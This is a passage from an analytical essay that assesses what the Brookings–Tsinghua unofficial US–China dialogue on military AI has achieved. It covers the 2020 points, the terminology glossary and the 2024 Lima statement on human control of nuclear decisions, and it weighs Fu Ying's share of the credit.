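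Fu's defenders can reply that Beijing would ignore a channel it did not trust. If she had attacked Chinese policy in the *Times*, she would have pleased American readers, but Beijing would probably have stopped listening to her, and its attention is what makes her worth talking to. Even if the sceptics are right and she only repeats the official position, Americans learn what it is, which was Kingsbury's reason for publishing her. When a Chinese team with official connections agrees to something, it is reasonable to guess that the government has no strong objection.

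This is a good explanation of why she stays close to policy, but it does not show that she also carries American arguments back to Beijing. Officials would trust a loyal publicist as readily as a loyal go-between, and a publicist does not need to report arguments they would dislike. The two might publish similar articles. To tell which she is, one would have to know what she says to officials in Beijing after talks, especially whether she has ever told them something they did not want to hear.

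It is easier to tell whether her American counterparts speak for themselves. Hass could publicly call the first official meeting on AI "shambolic", although his own government took part in it. Fu does not seem to have published anything as blunt about Chinese diplomacy, and Americans cannot tell whether she has no complaints or keeps them to herself.

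## What the talks have achieved

Whoever Fu speaks for, the talks she helped start can also be judged by their results. This is hard to do because the participants mostly report agreements among themselves, and governments seldom say where they got an idea.

### The points agreed in 2020

By the end of the third round, both teams had affirmed three points, according to Fu and John Allen. AI-enabled weapons should comply with international law, especially the rules that attackers must tell soldiers from civilians and must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. People should keep appropriate oversight or control of such weapons, and the two sides should keep talking. Allen added that the law should bind a weapon's developers as well as the soldiers who operate it. He also stressed that these were the experts' views and not necessarily their governments'.

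The governments had already accepted most of this. In 2019 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons, including China and the United States, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under these, the laws of war apply in full and humans remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. Government experts had finished drafting them that August, two months before the first Brookings–Tsinghua round. The Pentagon had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012. Working through the principles together may have helped the teams understand each other better, but it gave governments little new to adopt.

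Fu's essay called for official discussions on AI, and in November 2023 Biden and Xi endorsed a dialogue. By then ChatGPT had been out for a year and every large government was worried about AI, which probably explains the decision better than her essay does.

The Chinese team's scheme for grading weapons by five levels of autonomy was more original, although the names of the levels are much like those the car industry uses for self-driving cars. Neither government seems to have adopted it, and in a 2022 paper to the UN, China sorted autonomous weapons into just two classes, acceptable and unacceptable. Although the scheme failed as a policy proposal, it suggests that the Chinese team sometimes brought its own ideas.

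### The glossary

At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, the teams discussed the first six terms of their glossary: weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, human-machine interaction, and autonomy and automation (counted as one term). According to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published. They did not try to agree on a definition of each term. The glossary came out that August. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, a report for the state-owned *China Daily*, called it "shared", which makes it sound like more of an agreement than it was.

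The term "autonomous weapons system" shows why the comparison is useful. The Pentagon's directive uses it for any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, including weapons that an operator can still stop. China's 2018 paper to the UN listed five features of a lethal autonomous weapon, including that nobody could stop it once it had started and that it could learn and extend its own abilities beyond what people expected.

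Suppose an army builds a drone that picks its own targets but has a working off switch. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not under the Chinese one. If both presidents promised never to build autonomous weapons, only the American promise would rule out this drone, so each country could keep its word as it understood it and still accuse the other of cheating. A compromise definition written by academics would not have prevented this, because neither army would have been using it.

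Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter *ChinaTalk* in 2026, gave another example. When Xi asks for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean that the AI should be safe for users, or that China should be safe from foreign technology. So the glossary addresses a real problem. But it relies on what governments have published, and Schneider had complained that China published much less than the United States about its military AI. No official from either country appears to have said that negotiators used the glossary.

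### The Lima statement

The most impressive result claimed for the talks is the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings had reported in April that the experts on both sides agreed that humans, not AI, must control the final decision. At the Brookings webinar two months after Lima, Colin Kahl said the team was "proud" that the presidents had endorsed this principle. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, went further and said the agreement came from the publication of the glossary.

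Forrest's explanation doesn't fit the dates, because the experts reached their understanding at least four months before they published the glossary. Also, none of the glossary's first six terms is specifically about nuclear weapons. Kahl's claim is more careful, since someone can be proud of a result without having caused it.

The principle was also American policy before the experts announced it. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. Britain and France made a similar commitment that year. In May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. Kahl was the Pentagon's head of policy when it issued the 2022 review, and he later led the American team in the talks. The idea could easily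 have passed from the US government into the talks.

China's agreement still needs explaining. In September 2024, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, China declined to endorse a document that called for human control and involvement in the use of nuclear weapons. It may have objected to another part of the text, which covered many other subjects. But if the experts had already settled the question in Beijing by April, the refusal is a little odd.

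The wording of the Lima statement is better evidence of the talks' influence. American policy calls for human control over everything that informs or carries out a decision to use nuclear weapons, which would include early-warning systems. The Lima statement mentions only the decision itself, as the Brookings article does. But diplomats who could not get China to accept the broader wording would probably have settled for something like the Lima text anyway.

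*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), from Concordia AI's newsletter, instead attributes the Lima agreement to the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. This seems doubtful too, given how badly those talks went. But the governments had other ways to negotiate, and Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi in Beijing in August 2024.

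In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) give the talks less credit. They think each country considered the restraint a good idea for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. If that is right, nobody had to persuade either government to accept it. Brookings published their commentary, so they had no obvious motive to play down Brookings's role.

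There seems to be no public evidence that the talks made a difference, such as a statement from an official who worked on the Lima text that the experts' work had helped, a note from CISS to the foreign ministry, or a Chinese account of when and why Beijing made up its mind. A modest contribution is still plausible. The teams had been discussing AI and nuclear weapons for years, so Chinese officials who wanted advice on the American proposal had experts at home who knew the arguments. That is a guess, and the participants have not claimed it.

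The statement was also limited. A president who has a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack formally controls the decision, but may not be able to question the warning. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at CISS, has called for more detailed rules, according to the Concordia AI newsletter. He also wants other nuclear powers to join, but considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic.

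### The official talks

At the Geneva talks in May 2024, Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. A few weeks earlier, the Brookings article had suggested subjects for the meeting, including accidental escalation and AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and power grids, but the conversation drifted towards politics and trade.

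Two years passed before Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing, in May 2026, to try again. MacCarthy and Schonander trace the change to April, when the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found unknown weaknesses in software and would not be released to the public. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted the new talks to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other non-state actors. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had discussed this danger in February, but fear of the new model is enough to explain the governments' interest.

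Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took place after four months, on 20 September, as part of trade negotiations in New York that he and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers AI in one sentence that mentions no agenda or result. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

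The state visit that followed produced more. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that the governments had agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Bessent later said he expected the November round to cover incident alerts, checks on advanced systems before release, and human authority over important decisions. China's public summary did not mention these subjects, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for the round or said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report, or what the other side should do after an alert.

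An existing channel may also go unused. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defense secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond Lima, and it is close to what the two teams said about human oversight in 2020. So far the evidence for the agreement is Bessent's description. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called in Shenzhen for keeping AI under human control, which is less specific. It is unclear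 whether the separate November round took place.

Neither government has publicly connected any of this to the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The most suggestive coincidence is the timing of Xiao Qian's proposals. She proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents in May 2026, and on 3 September, three weeks before the governments announced their channel, she suggested starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). But others had proposed similar measures. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University, had also called for incident reporting and crisis communication in May, and the American analyst Paul Triolo had suggested a crisis-management mechanism.

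Xiao did not claim any credit. She complained that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda, which had left the Americans to propose most of the topics. She sounded like someone outside the official process, and so did Hass and Edelman in the July 2026 Brookings podcast. They speculated about what the presidents meant to discuss, and Edelman wondered whether Trump and Xi could talk about AI and bioterrorism, then answered himself, "Who knows." Trade officials were in charge of the September talks, whereas the dialogue's contacts are mostly in foreign policy and defence.

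### Reasons for doubt

Xiao has been fairly frank about how little the talks can do. At the 2025 webinar she said that they had met their original aims, but the trust she described was "among our experts". She said that distrust and technological competition between the governments had made it less certain that the two countries could agree on confidence-building measures. In her September article she wrote that the main obstacles to official progress are more political than technical. This is a problem for Track II, which mostly produces technical understanding, because more technical papers won't make unwilling governments cooperate.

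Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, said at an event in October 2026 that it matters to have a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Unofficial talks can prepare for such approval but cannot bring it about.

Former US officials who have negotiated with China tend to expect less from official talks than Track II participants do. Kimmel asked seven former officials and six participants in Track II or AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for such talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more hopeful about nearly every topic. The sample was very small, and Kimmel found the thirteen people mostly through personal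 contacts. The former officials' pessimism may also reflect the difficulty of their old jobs as much as better judgement. But they have seen agreements fail, and nuclear risk, one of the two topics they thought feasible, is the subject of the Lima statement.

Hawks in Washington have a stronger complaint, which Kimmel summarises and disputes. They say China can use talks to look like a responsible power, or to delay binding rules, while giving up almost nothing, and they point to its record on earlier promises about hacking and trade. Their complaint is about official talks, but it also applies to unofficial ones, since a Track II statement requires even less of Beijing. Kimmel replies that some dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make weapons, threaten both countries, so cooperation on them need not be a favour to either. This is a good argument for talking about those dangers, but it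 doesn't show that any particular set of talks has reduced them.

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue is one of several Track II channels on AI between China and the West; Concordia AI counts twelve, according to Kimmel. Some participants in these channels know one another and read the same reports. When an idea from these circles appears in official policy, it is hard to tell which channel it came through, or whether officials would have adopted it without any of them. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks have a stronger claim than most to have influenced policy on military questions, because they have focused on national security since 2019.

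### How much of the credit is Fu's

Neither Brookings' April 2024 article nor its July 2026 podcast names Fu, though both discuss the dialogue at some length. The article names no participants from either side, so its omission of Fu means little. The podcast's omission means more, because Hass and Edelman looked back over seven years of talks and mentioned only one Chinese participant, Xiao. At the 2025 webinar, Kahl and Forrest did not mention Fu when they talked about Lima, and the participants credited the glossary to a working group.

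Fu's strongest claim to influence is her role in starting the talks. Brookings approached her in 2019, and the talks began within three months. She helped lead the three rounds that produced the 2020 points, and she publicly put her name to them when US–China relations were very bad. A scholar without her rank might have found it harder to gather Chinese experts to discuss weapons with Americans, although nobody seems to have made this argument.

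Fu was still urging cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI in February 2026, at the Munich Security Conference, according to the Concordia AI newsletter. But there is no public evidence that she drafted the glossary, worked on the nuclear understanding, or contributed to the official talks. If the dialogue helped produce the Lima statement, Fu deserves some of the credit for agreeing to start it, as do the people at Brookings who asked her.
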